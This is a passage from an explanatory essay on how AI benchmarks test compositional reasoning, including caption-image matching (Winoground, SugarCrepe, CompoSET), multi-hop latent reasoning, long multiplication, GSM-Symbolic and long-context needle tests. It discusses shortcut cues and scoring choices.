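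Most of the remaining errors are still errors of perception. An AI judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to perception, and a second judge attributed 72%. Since 58% of the questions include an image, perception would account for many errors even if visual questions were no harder than the rest. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). More than half of the miscounts were off by one.

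Among the candidate questions, including those the researchers later dropped, people did best on the visual ones, with 84% right, and worst on mathematics and symbol manipulation, with 76%. For the models, the order was reversed. People are an imperfect standard, since a single person working without tools was right 90.8% of the time on the 136 original questions that the benchmark kept.

Few of these visual errors are clear failures of global integration. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam, and another is the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model can answer both by inspecting one object at a time, if it finds each object and keeps track of the results. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, contributed to 16% of the failures that the judge examined. A model that counts every key correctly may still miss a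 word formed by the picture as a whole.

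## Matching captions to images when the words are the same

Captions allow stricter control than pictures, because two sentences can use exactly the same words and still describe different scenes. Winoground (Thrush et al.) has 400 groups, each with two such captions and two photographs. Four specialists in language and vision wrote the captions and searched a picture agency's collection for matching photographs.

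### Three scores from four numbers

A VLM gives each combination of caption and photograph a number for how well they match, so every group produces a table of four scores. These are invented:

| | Photo of a tree in a cart | Photo of a cart in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| "the tree is in the shopping cart" | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| "the shopping cart is in the tree" | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Winoground derives three results from such a table, and reports each as the share of groups that pass:

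- The *text score* asks whether each photo scores higher with its own caption than with the other one. This model gets the first photo right (0.32 against 0.30) but fails on the second (0.28 against 0.29).
- The *image score* asks whether each caption scores higher with its own photo. The model fails here too, because the second caption prefers the wrong photo (0.30 against 0.28).
- The *group score*, a joint score, requires a pass on both.

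If the four numbers are random, the chance level for the text score is 1/4, because it involves two comparisons that have no number in common and each succeeds half the time. The same goes for the image score. The chance level for the group score is 1/6, as Delisle and Perona (2026) explain in *CompoSET*. A group passes exactly when both correct combinations outscore both wrong ones, which happens in 2 × 2 = 4 of the 24 possible rankings of four numbers. The chance level isn't 1/16 because the four comparisons reuse the same four numbers and so aren't independent.

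A model that detects only which words occur gives both captions the same score for any photo, so all three of its results are zero, which is worse than random guessing.

In the first results, from 2022, the best scores among 19 model versions were 38.0% for text, 20.5% for image and 14.5% for group, so every model was below chance on the last two. People scored 89.5%, 88.5% and 85.5%. The human figures are probably too low, since participants saw one caption and one photo at a time and said whether they matched. For example, all ten people who judged "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" accepted it for both photos, though one photo fits it better.

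Some groups also test more than word order. According to an audit reported in *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual text. A few groups are easier than intended. For example, the swap between "presenting the watch" and "watching the present" changes the forms of the words, so a model could match the captions by detecting "watching" alone. Such changes are common in the 26 groups whose swaps involve both objects and relations. CLIP had a group score of 38% on those groups and 6% on the rest. The 26 groups accounted for 10 of the 32 that it got right.

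### Why CLIP can ignore word order

CLIP is a *dual encoder*, meaning it turns the image and the caption separately into lists of numbers and scores the match by how similar the two lists are. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP and three other models on ARO, a set of more than 50,000 items. A typical item shows a horse eating grass, with two candidate captions, "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse".

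With two captions to choose from, CLIP averaged 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. When the wrong caption swapped two objects' properties, CLIP scored 62% and another model, BLIP, scored 88%. In a task with five orderings of one caption, CLIP chose the original 46% of the time. A model that ignored word order would average 20% on that task, so "bag of words" describes CLIP only roughly.

The study also explains why nobody had noticed. Researchers usually tested these models on retrieval, which means finding the caption that matches a photo, or the photo that matches a caption, among thousands. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every caption and found that most models lost only a little accuracy. Most also lost only a little when the team cut each image into nine squares and shuffled those instead.

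CLIP's training is itself a retrieval task, called contrastive training:

1. Take a batch of pictures from the web with their captions.
2. Compute the similarity of every picture to every caption in the batch.
3. Adjust the network so that each picture is most similar to its own caption, and each caption to its own picture.

If a batch contains one picture of a horse eating grass, the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to match it to its caption. Word order would help only if another caption in the batch used nearly the same words for a different scene, which rarely happens in a varied collection. A network that ignores word order can therefore do almost as well in training as one that uses it, so training does little to teach it word order.

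The obvious remedy is to include such captions in the training batch. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained CLIP further, adding captions with swapped nouns, verbs or phrases and photos that closely resembled those already in the batch. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations and from 46% to 86% on the five orderings, with no substantial loss on ordinary tasks. The network appeared to have learned to use word order.

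### Choosing a caption without the picture

A model can reject the caption "the grass is eating the horse" without using the image, because grass does not eat horses. Many of the wrong captions in ARO and similar tests are just as implausible, or are ungrammatical.

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well two models could pick the right caption without receiving the picture. One scores how plausible a sentence is and the other how grammatical it is. On nine of ten tasks from three benchmarks, at least one of them beat all 17 versions of CLIP in the comparison. On ARO's swapped properties, the plausibility model scored 82.6% and the best CLIP 63.4%. On reordered captions from COCO, a standard photo collection, the grammar model scored 74.3% and the best CLIP 44.9%.

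Their replacement, SugarCrepe, contains 7,512 items, each made up of a photo, a right caption and a wrong one. They built it in three stages:

1. ChatGPT wrote the wrong captions by replacing, swapping or adding an object or a property, or by replacing a relation, with instructions to keep the sentence sensible and fluent.
2. People removed any "wrong" caption that was also true of the photo.
3. A program computed how much the plausibility and grammar models preferred the right caption in each item. For every item where they preferred it by some margin, it kept one where they preferred the wrong caption by about the same margin.

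They also used the new test to recheck the remedy. The table compares CLIP after ordinary further training with CLIP after training on wrong captions like those in the test. The older method uses fixed rules to generate wrong captions, as ARO does.

| Kind of wrong caption | How the test makes it | Ordinary training | Training on wrong captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word replaced | Older method | 77.1% | 94.5% |
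| Word replaced | SugarCrepe | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| Words swapped | Older method | 68.8% | 94.5% |
| Words swapped | SugarCrepe | 70.8% | 76.2% |

For swapped words, a gain of 26 points shrinks to 5. The network had evidently learned mostly to recognise captions generated by rules, though the smaller gains may be real.

On SugarCrepe, the two text-only models score between 49% and 50% because the third stage balances the items against them. Their scores therefore don't show that the test is free of shortcuts a third model could find.

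Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) tested other text models in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*. One trained on web captions and then on COCO captions averaged 82.3% on SugarCrepe without seeing the pictures, while CLIP averaged 72.9% with them. Length is one cue, because the wrong caption is longer when ChatGPT adds an object or a property, and a longer sentence usually has a lower total probability. Choosing the caption that the language model LLaMA rated more probable was right on 92% to 94% of these items. When LLaMA's score was divided by caption length, the same rule was right on 52% of added properties and 16% of added objects. The right captions also come from COCO, so a model can learn to recognize their style. The grammar model used to balance SugarCrepe averaged 53%, but two others from its family averaged 68% and 69%.

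Because of these cues, a better score on SugarCrepe is weak evidence that a model better understands how objects and properties combine. None of this proves that CLIP relies on the cues, and its lower score suggests that it does not use them fully.

Udandarao and colleagues recommend drawing right and wrong captions from the same source and scoring them in groups, as Winoground does. Group scoring is the stronger measure. In Winoground, a text-only model ranks the same caption higher for both photos, so its text score is zero no matter how well it detects differences in style.

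### When the two pictures differ in everything

The photos can still contain unintended cues. Some benchmarks pair a real photograph with a generated one, and a model may be able to tell those apart without using the caption. Even real photographs of a tree in a cart and a cart in a tree will also differ in background, lighting and camera angle. Delisle and Perona calculate that paired images in earlier tests differ in 97% of their pixels on average.

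Their own test, CompoSET, from October 2026, contains 1,776 edited versions of 80 generated but natural-looking scenes. Each version has one change, such as a red tin that becomes blue, and only 8% of the pixels change on average. All 22 dual encoders they tested scored at or below chance. They conclude that much of the apparent progress on earlier tests came from differences between whole images.

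I read the result a little differently. Only 350 of the edits are swaps, which keep the same elements and reassign them. The other four fifths change one property or object, so the captions differ in a word or phrase, such as "a red metal tin" and "a blue metal tin". A bag-of-words model could tell those captions apart. A model that fails on them has probably left the tin out of its summary of a busy scene, before it even has to match properties to objects. Winoground results hint at the same weakness. Most of the 2022 models had a group score of zero on photos from a single series, which usually show the same people against a similar background.

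### Does the group score hide ability?

In the invented table above, the model fails every test. But the two correct combinations add up to 0.60 and the two wrong ones to 0.59, so if the model had to give each photo a different caption, it would match them correctly. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) proposes counting this as a success. Its *group matching score* requires only that the correct pairing has the highest total. Two photos and two captions can be paired in two ways, so chance is 1/2.

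A little algebra shows how the scores are related. For any table of four numbers, let

- *m* be the total of the correct combinations minus the total of the wrong ones,
- *c* be the difference between the two rows, ignoring its sign, which measures a general preference for one caption,
- *p* be the difference between the two columns, ignoring its sign, which measures a general preference for one photo.

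A model passes the text score if *m* > *c*, the image score if *m* > *p*, the group score if *m* is greater than both, and group matching if *m* > 0. In the example, *m* is 0.01, *c* is 0.03 and *p* is 0.05. The model has noticed which caption goes with which photo, but its general preferences are stronger. This is also how a model can score below chance on groups while doing better than chance on matching, as these Winoground results show:

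| | Group score | Group matching |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 16.67% | 50.00% |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25% | 60.00% |
| SmolVLM, 256M parameters | 7.25% | 61.75% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | 67.00% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 91.38% |

Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score systematically underestimates ability. They point out that the second column can be turned into the first by briefly training a model on the pairings it has chosen, because it will then pass the ordinary group score wherever it chose correctly. They also repeat this process, starting with the model's most confident pairings and gradually adding the rest, which raises SigLIP-B16 to 72.5%. The method never uses the right answers, but it does train on the test items.

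Much of the jump comes from the new chance level. If a model solves some groups and picks at random in the rest, a matching score of 67% means that it solves 34% of them, and CLIP's 60% means that it solves 20%. The human figure of 85.5% is an ordinary group score, so it isn't directly comparable to GPT-4.1's 91.38%, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the first result above human performance. People would presumably also do better if they knew that each caption belonged to exactly one photo.

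The main objection is that group matching uses the fact that the four items form two pairs, so one easy decision settles the other. When someone searches a photo library with a single caption, that information isn't available, and a model's general preference for one photo produces a wrong result.

Zhu and colleagues partly address this by dropping the groups and matching all of Winoground's photos to all of its captions at once. SigLIP-B16 then gave 44.38% of photos the right caption. They present this as a large improvement on its group score of 10.25%, but a model that found the right group and guessed between its two captions would get about 50%. The result is therefore no evidence that SigLIP uses word order. (Their result on ColorSwap, where the captions exchange colours, is better evidence. There SigLIP gave 88% of the images the right caption without groups, far more than such guessing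 would.)

Group matching therefore tests something narrower than the group score does. With 400 groups, even CLIP's 60% is about four standard errors above chance, and a pure bag-of-words model would always have *m* = 0, so dual encoders do capture some information about who does what to whom. That information may still be too weak to decide an ordinary choice, which group matching does not test.

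### Models that read the picture and the words together

Winoground scores rose sharply with VLMs that process the picture and the text in one network and answer in words. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, reached a group score of 69.75% without any of these adjustments. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a fairly small open model, and 66.0% with a filter based on the subjects, relations and objects in each caption. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what is now possible.

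One likely reason for the improvement is that a dual encoder has to summarise the image without access to the caption. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, placed the question before the image in two VLMs and found that the question changed how the models represented each object. A simple classifier could detect from an object's representation alone whether the question was about that object, but it performed at chance when the question was left out.

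They then extracted this "relevant" signal and added it to a different object. This could make the model answer "two" when asked how many green shapes were in a picture that had only one. The change worked about 60% of the time for counting questions and nearly always for yes-or-no and spatial questions, so the network does use the signal. But processing images and text together is not enough by itself, since SmolVLM also does this and its group score was no better than CLIP's.

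### Binding objects to places

Some older tests of spatial relations have become too easy for current models. Qwen3.5-9B, an open vision-language model, scores 93% and 95% on two tests that ask about objects in ordinary photographs. *Constella* (Fan, Liu et al., 2026) introduced a harder test, FineBind, whose questions refer to two to five objects in a crowded photo. A question may ask which of three objects is highest, or where one of several similar objects lies. The model has to match each description to the right object and locate each object before comparing them. Qwen3.5-9B scored 53.2% on FineBind's 500 test questions.

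Constella is a training method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that gets extra visual information. The copy gets an enlarged view containing all the objects in the question, a close-up of each object, and an adjustment to its attention that links each close-up to its place in the view. The model being trained gets only the original photo and learns to match the copy's predictions as it writes its own answers. Training on 2,500 questions raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score from 53.2% to 66.2% and a 4-billion-parameter version's score from 45.8% to 62.4%.

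The scores of the copies, before any training, say something about where the difficulty lies:

| What the untrained model receives | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original photo | 45.8% | 53.2% |
| Enlarged view and close-ups | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| The same, with each close-up linked to its place | 90.0% | 63.4% |

Larger images hardly helped, so lack of visible detail was not the main problem. Linking objects to places helped the smaller model greatly, which suggests that it could compare positions once it was given those links. The larger model gained only 10 points from the same intervention. Either it failed for other reasons or the intervention, which acts on two particular layers, worked less well on it. I don't think two models are enough to tell which.

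FineBind's scoring is less strict than Winoground's. It scores each answer separately, so a model can gain points by relying on typical arrangements, such as a lamp above a table. The data include mirror images of some photos, which reverse the answers to left-right questions. Giving credit only when both answers in such a pair are correct would remove any benefit from a fixed left-right bias.

There is some evidence that the training taught more than the question format. The 9B model also improved on nine other spatial tests, by 19 points on one that requires several logical steps and by less than 8 on each of the others. But it got worse on all four tests of mathematics and general reasoning, falling from 91.4% to 85.0% on one set of mathematics problems.

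## Reasoning problems that combine several steps

FineBind's questions require a short chain of steps, since a model has to find each object before it can compare their positions. Written questions can require much longer chains, in which each step uses the result of the previous one. But a model may need only one step to answer a question designed to require several.

The question "In the year Scarlett Johansson was born, which country hosted the Summer Olympics?" is meant to take two steps: finding that she was born in 1984, then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is an American actor, so many texts mention her and the United States together, and a model that has learned this association can answer correctly without using the year. Even a model that ignores her name could guess correctly, because the United States has hosted more Summer Olympics than any other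 country.

### Steps that the model does not write down

Researchers call each step a *hop* and the intermediate result, here 1984, the *bridge*. The shortcut is hardest to spot in tests of *hidden* (or latent) reasoning, where the model must answer immediately, without writing down the bridge.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested whether models internally retrieve the bridge, the intermediate answer that connects two steps, and then use it. In the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They checked whether the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" strengthened the network's internal signal for him, and whether strengthening that signal further helped the model use what it had learned about his mother. For some kinds of relation, they found signs of both steps in more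 than 80% of prompts. On average, the evidence was substantial only for the first step, and larger models improved only on that step. Other studies, summarised in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), found that later layers often fail to use a bridge that the network has correctly retrieved.

These signals don't prove that the model reached the answer through the two steps, because it could have simply learned to associate the first name with the answer. Test makers can search large collections of web text and drop every question whose first name and answer appear together. They can also drop questions that a model still gets right when part of the question is missing. These filters are never complete, because companies rarely publish their training text.

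*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) uses a stricter test with invented facts. After extra training on these facts, models recalled each one perfectly, but without written steps they combined two of them no better than chance. They could combine an invented fact with a real one. The result therefore depends heavily on the test. Unfiltered questions probably overstate how well models reason without written steps, and invented facts may understate it, because models seem to handle facts learned in a short round of extra training differently from those learned in their original training.

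*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) uses questions that combine real facts in unlikely ways, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" "CoT" is chain of thought, the steps a model writes before answering. Always giving the most common answer to a type of question would be right less than 5% of the time. Greenblatt also avoided phrases like "the 17th US president", because that phrase is used so often to introduce Andrew Johnson that identifying him from it hardly counts as a step.

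| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four hops, every model was at or near chance. In the last two rows, the prompt adds the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers are irrelevant to the answer, but they give the network more positions at which to compute, and adding them raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two hops from 46% to 60%. Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround, and there is a small chance that unseen reasoning inflated its scores.

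A newer model goes further in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, where Subramani asked it for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's airport is named after the inventor, and each version of the question identifies the city differently.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
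| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river through Ulm" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but "Albert Einstein's birth city" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Subramani made up many of the questions for this test, so memorised answers are unlikely. The test was informal, with 24 prompts tried 20 or 50 times each, and these four are among those Subramani picked as most instructive. Still, each extra link lowers the score, as one would expect if the model really takes the steps. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops and Sol's at two or three. One suggested cause is that Astra passes data through the same layers more than once, which gives it several chances to look up a stored fact.

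The ability to combine steps does seem to come late. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt contains every fact needed. It lists three people's birth years, says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. The best models in the study, transformers with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, were right only about 50% of the time, and their advantage over guessing mostly disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. They were almost perfect on questions that took a single hop. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, was perfect on two and three hops in Greenblatt's version of this test, where the prompt included a table of facts for each hop and repeated the problem.

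### New commands from known words

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, an early test of whether networks can recombine words rather than facts. It contains about 20,000 commands, each paired with the actions that carry it out, so "walk twice" is paired with two walking actions. In the best-known version, the training data includes "jump" only as a command on its own, along with many longer commands that use other verbs. The network must then carry out commands like "jump twice", which combine words from training in a new way.

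The networks of the time were right on more than 99% of commands when the test set was a random sample, but on only about 1% of the new "jump" commands. When Lake and Baroni instead held back longer commands with "turn left", accuracy was about 90%, because the left-turn action had already appeared in training as part of other commands, such as "walk left". The network had apparently learned which actions go with which surroundings, and in training a jump never appeared next to anything else. As with the stars and moons, the training data didn't rule out the network's mistake, since every example fitted the rule that "jump" always stands alone.

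### Long multiplication as a graph

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, studied problems with more steps, including long multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a task of picking numbers from a list. They drew each problem as a graph. The inputs are the starting points, each operation is a node linked to the values it uses, and the last node is the answer. For 47 × 36, the school method gives this graph:

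1. Multiply 6 by 7 to get 42. Write 2 and carry 4.
2. Multiply 6 by 4 to get 24, and add the carried 4 to get 28. Joined to the 2, this makes 282.
3. Multiply 3 by 7 to get 21. Write 1 and carry 2.
4. Multiply 3 by 4 to get 12, and add the carried 2 to get 14. Joined to the 1, this makes 141.
5. Shift 141 one place to the left to get 1,410, and add 282. The answer is 1,692.

The graph has two branches, one for each digit of 36, which meet only in the last step. The longest chain has five operations: multiply, carry, add, join and sum. Larger numbers make the graph wider and deeper. Multiplying two two-digit numbers takes four one-digit products, while multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25.

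Some digits of the answer need very little of this graph. The final 2 in 1,692 comes from 6 × 7 alone. Dziri and colleagues measured how much of the uncertainty about each output digit disappears once one pair of input digits is known. For products of two-digit numbers, written with four digits, the most useful pairs gave:

| Digit of the product | Most useful pair of input digits | Uncertainty removed |
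|---|---|---|
| First | Both first digits | 79% |
| Second | Both first digits | 10% |
| Third | Both last digits | 11% |
| Fourth | Both last digits | 100% |

Good local shortcuts exist for the outer digits of a product but not for the middle ones. Consistent with this, the models often got the outer digits right even when the whole product was wrong. A benchmark that gave credit for each digit would reward these partly correct answers, while one that scored the whole product, like a joint score, would not.

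The share of multiplication answers that were entirely correct fell from nearly 100% for the smallest numbers to nearly zero for the largest, which had five digits each. For two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT scored 55% and GPT-4 59%. The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training it on every written step did not help with larger problems either, which agrees with what Abbe and colleagues later found for scratchpads that copy out a known procedure.

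Dziri and colleagues conclude that the models match pieces of a problem's graph to pieces they have already seen. Their main evidence is that the partial computations in correctly answered problems had occurred more often in the training data than those in wrongly answered ones. This is only a correlation, and the correctly answered problems may also have been easier, which could explain part of it. For example, a product with several zeros shares its pieces with many other products and is also simpler to work out. Stronger evidence comes from four-digit by two-digit products, a size missing from the training data, where 82.3% of the correct answers came with at least one mistake in the written steps. The model must have reached many of those answers without following the steps it wrote.

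The paper also offers a proof that errors build up. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability *ε*, and that a wrong result gets back on track with probability at most *c* at each later step. If *s* is the chance of being right after some step, the chance after the next one is at most (1 − *ε*)*s* + *c*(1 − *s*). Over a long chain, this bound settles at

*c* / (*c* + *ε*).

With an error rate of 1% and a recovery rate of 0.1%, long chains are right at most 9% of the time. Dziri and colleagues argue that recovery is rare in their tasks because a wrong number seldom becomes right again by luck. If something catches mistakes and raises the recovery rate to 10%, the limit rises to 91%.

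### Changing the numbers in a school problem

A model could also find an answer by matching the whole problem to one it has seen. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* with GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. This gave 50 versions of the same 100-question test, all requiring the same reasoning.

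Scores varied between versions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. The paper treats this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance could produce it. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, regardless of the numbers, would typically have best and worst scores about 18 points apart across 50 such tests. The direction of the change is more informative. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems than on typical variants, though the drop for GPT-4o was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. This is consistent with some models having seen the originals in training. But all 25 models took the same 100 originals, so if those happened to have slightly easier numbers, every model would tend to do better on them.

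Adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer reduced accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65% on problems of this kind, and the accuracy of stronger models also fell considerably. Some models did no better when the prompt included eight worked solutions of the same problem with different numbers and without the extra clause.

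In most school math problems, every number matters, and a phrase saying that some items are different usually calls for subtraction. A rule that turns such phrases into operations is a local shortcut, and it fails when a problem contains a phrase of this kind that is irrelevant.

### Two disputes over The Illusion of Thinking

By 2025, companies were training *reasoning models*, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave such models puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's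 agent unless their own agent is present.

Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both scored zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models wrote less before answering, although they were well below their output limit. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt contained the solution procedure.

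One of the two main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the original study had marked models wrong on impossible puzzles. This objection was correct, and the revised paper leaves those puzzles out.

The other objection is that a long list of moves may not fit in the output. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, while the limit was 64,000. But eight disks need only about 2,600. Lawsen suggests that models cut their answers short well before the limit, and one model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some failures, but it does not explain illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first wrong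 move came at around move 40 of 255.

This looks more like reliance on familiar cases than like small errors adding up at a constant rate. If a model typically goes wrong after about 40 moves, its error rate is around 2.5% per move. At that rate it would finish the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks. Individual moves apparently became less reliable in larger puzzles, although the rule for choosing them is the same.

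Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection about output length. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and gave it the current position before each request. It still began to fail at around eight disks, so output length was not the only problem.

Their River Crossing results were very different. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take nearly 200 trips, but struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle is easier because it has a simple routine, in which one pair ferries each of the others across and comes back for the next. Everyone stays with their own agent, so no planning is needed. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how much a puzzle requires global integration. The Tower of Hanoi also has a routine,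 in which every second move shifts the smallest disk in the same direction around the pegs, and each move in between is the only legal move of another disk. Failures on it are therefore mostly evidence about how reliably a model carries out a routine.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. Both points seem right. The models could state the procedure in a program, but their failed move lists show that they could not reliably follow it by themselves.

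### Machine-checked proofs and what they change

The puzzle results all come from models released by mid-2025, and AI systems now produce much longer chains of correct steps. In 2026 they wrote long proofs of research mathematics in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Even a careful model that makes one error per 100,000 lines on average would have only about a one in 22,000 chance of writing a flawless million-line proof if it could not correct errors. The checker rejects faulty steps so that the model can try again. In the terms of Dziri and colleagues, this raises the recovery rate *c*. Their theorem still holds, but the assumption that recovery is rare does not describe a system like this.

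The new methods for carrying out steps mostly work around the local strategy. A written step may depend on only a few earlier lines, a program does the exact arithmetic, and the checker removes mistakes. Tests of hidden reasoning also show some change inside the models, but the best result there is four or five hops, compared with thousands of lines when the steps are written out.

A checker can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it will be useful much later in the proof. Choosing useful steps depends on seeing how the many parts of the argument fit together. The proofs are therefore evidence of some ability to integrate distant parts of an argument, though how much of that ability belongs to the model depends on how much people guided the approach.

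Checking each step also doesn't catch a misread question. In the kiwi problem, the model wrongly turned a remark about size into a subtraction. But 88 − 5 = 83 is correct arithmetic, so a checker that looked only at the calculations would accept the whole solution. Kelly and colleagues still found some errors of this kind in 2026 with their exam of easy questions.

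## Long-document tests, from finding one sentence to using the whole text

The kiwi problem is a few lines long, but current models accept far longer inputs. The *context window*, the most text a model can take in at once, is about a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, enough to hold *War and Peace*. A question about a text that long may depend on all of it or on a single sentence, so a long input does not by itself make a task global.

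### One sentence in a long text

A *needle task* hides one or a few facts in a long text and asks for them. Greg Kamradt published the original in 2023. He took a long series of unrelated essays and inserted a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He then asked the model what the best thing to do in San Francisco was. He repeated the test with texts of different lengths and with the sentence at different points in the text.

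Finding one sentence in a long document is a local task when that sentence contains the whole answer. Jain and Velingker (2026) point out in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* that a model that has found the sentence can ignore the rest of the text. The sentence is also easy to find, because the question repeats its words. Matching words is a local shortcut that fails when the two have no words in common.

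*NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) removes the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence. In one example, the hidden sentence says that Stuart "has been vegan for years", and the question is which character cannot eat brandade. To answer, the model has to connect being vegan with brandade, which contains fish. In the first results, GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% on 32,000-token texts, and most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score.

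In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) adapted NoLiMa for newer models and for texts of up to a million characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Models had to cite the lines that supported each answer. In one version, a second hidden sentence stated the linking fact, so a complete citation needed both sentences. Gemini 3 Flash cited each of them more than 99% of the time, and GPT-5 cited them 95% and 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main sentence 65% of the time and the linking one only 21%. It may have found the linking sentence more often than that, since a model trained on what is in brandade can answer without citing it. The missed main sentences are better evidence that it failed to find relevant text.

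*RULER*, which researchers at NVIDIA published in 2024, makes the task harder in other ways. Eight of its thirteen tasks hide one or more needles. Another sets one variable to a number, a second variable equal to the first, and so on, and the model must list every variable that has that number. In two tasks, the model must find the most common words, and in the last two it must answer questions that combine several facts. In the first results, almost all of the 17 models were nearly perfect on the original needle task. Their developers claimed that all of them could handle at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half still did well on RULER at that length.

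Recent scores at much greater lengths are far from perfect. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) ran RULER at 256,000 and 500,000 tokens. Without search tools, Claude Opus 4.5 found 62.5% of the required items and GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.5%. At least for Opus, the misses are partly due to input size, because both lengths exceed its 200,000-token window.

### A warning from Long Range Arena

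A benchmark can have long inputs and still reward a preference for local patterns. Google researchers released *Long Range Arena* in 2020 to compare networks on inputs of about 1,000 to 16,000 symbols. One task was to classify a film review read letter by letter. Another was to determine whether a dashed line joined two dots in an image, which the network received as a single sequence of pixels. The hardest version of that task used sequences of 16,384 pixels, and every type of transformer in the first tests scored at chance on it.

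In 2021 the state-space model S4 solved the hardest task and did much better on the others. This could mean that state-space models are better at connecting distant parts of an input, but S4 and its relatives also start training with a useful bias. In these models, the influence of one symbol on another changes smoothly with distance and tends to fade. A standard transformer lacks this bias and has to learn from a fairly small training set that neighbouring pixels or letters belong together.

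Later work supports this second explanation. Amos, Berant and Gupta found in 2023 that the gap nearly closed when transformers were first trained to fill in missing parts of the benchmark's own inputs. *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena* (2025) found that most of the performance on the benchmark comes from short-range dependencies. This can happen because the benchmark's makers controlled the length of the input but not the distance between the parts that mattered. In the film reviews, for example, a word like "dull" or "superb" is strong evidence of how to classify a review, and its letters are next to each other.

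### Counting over thousands of entries

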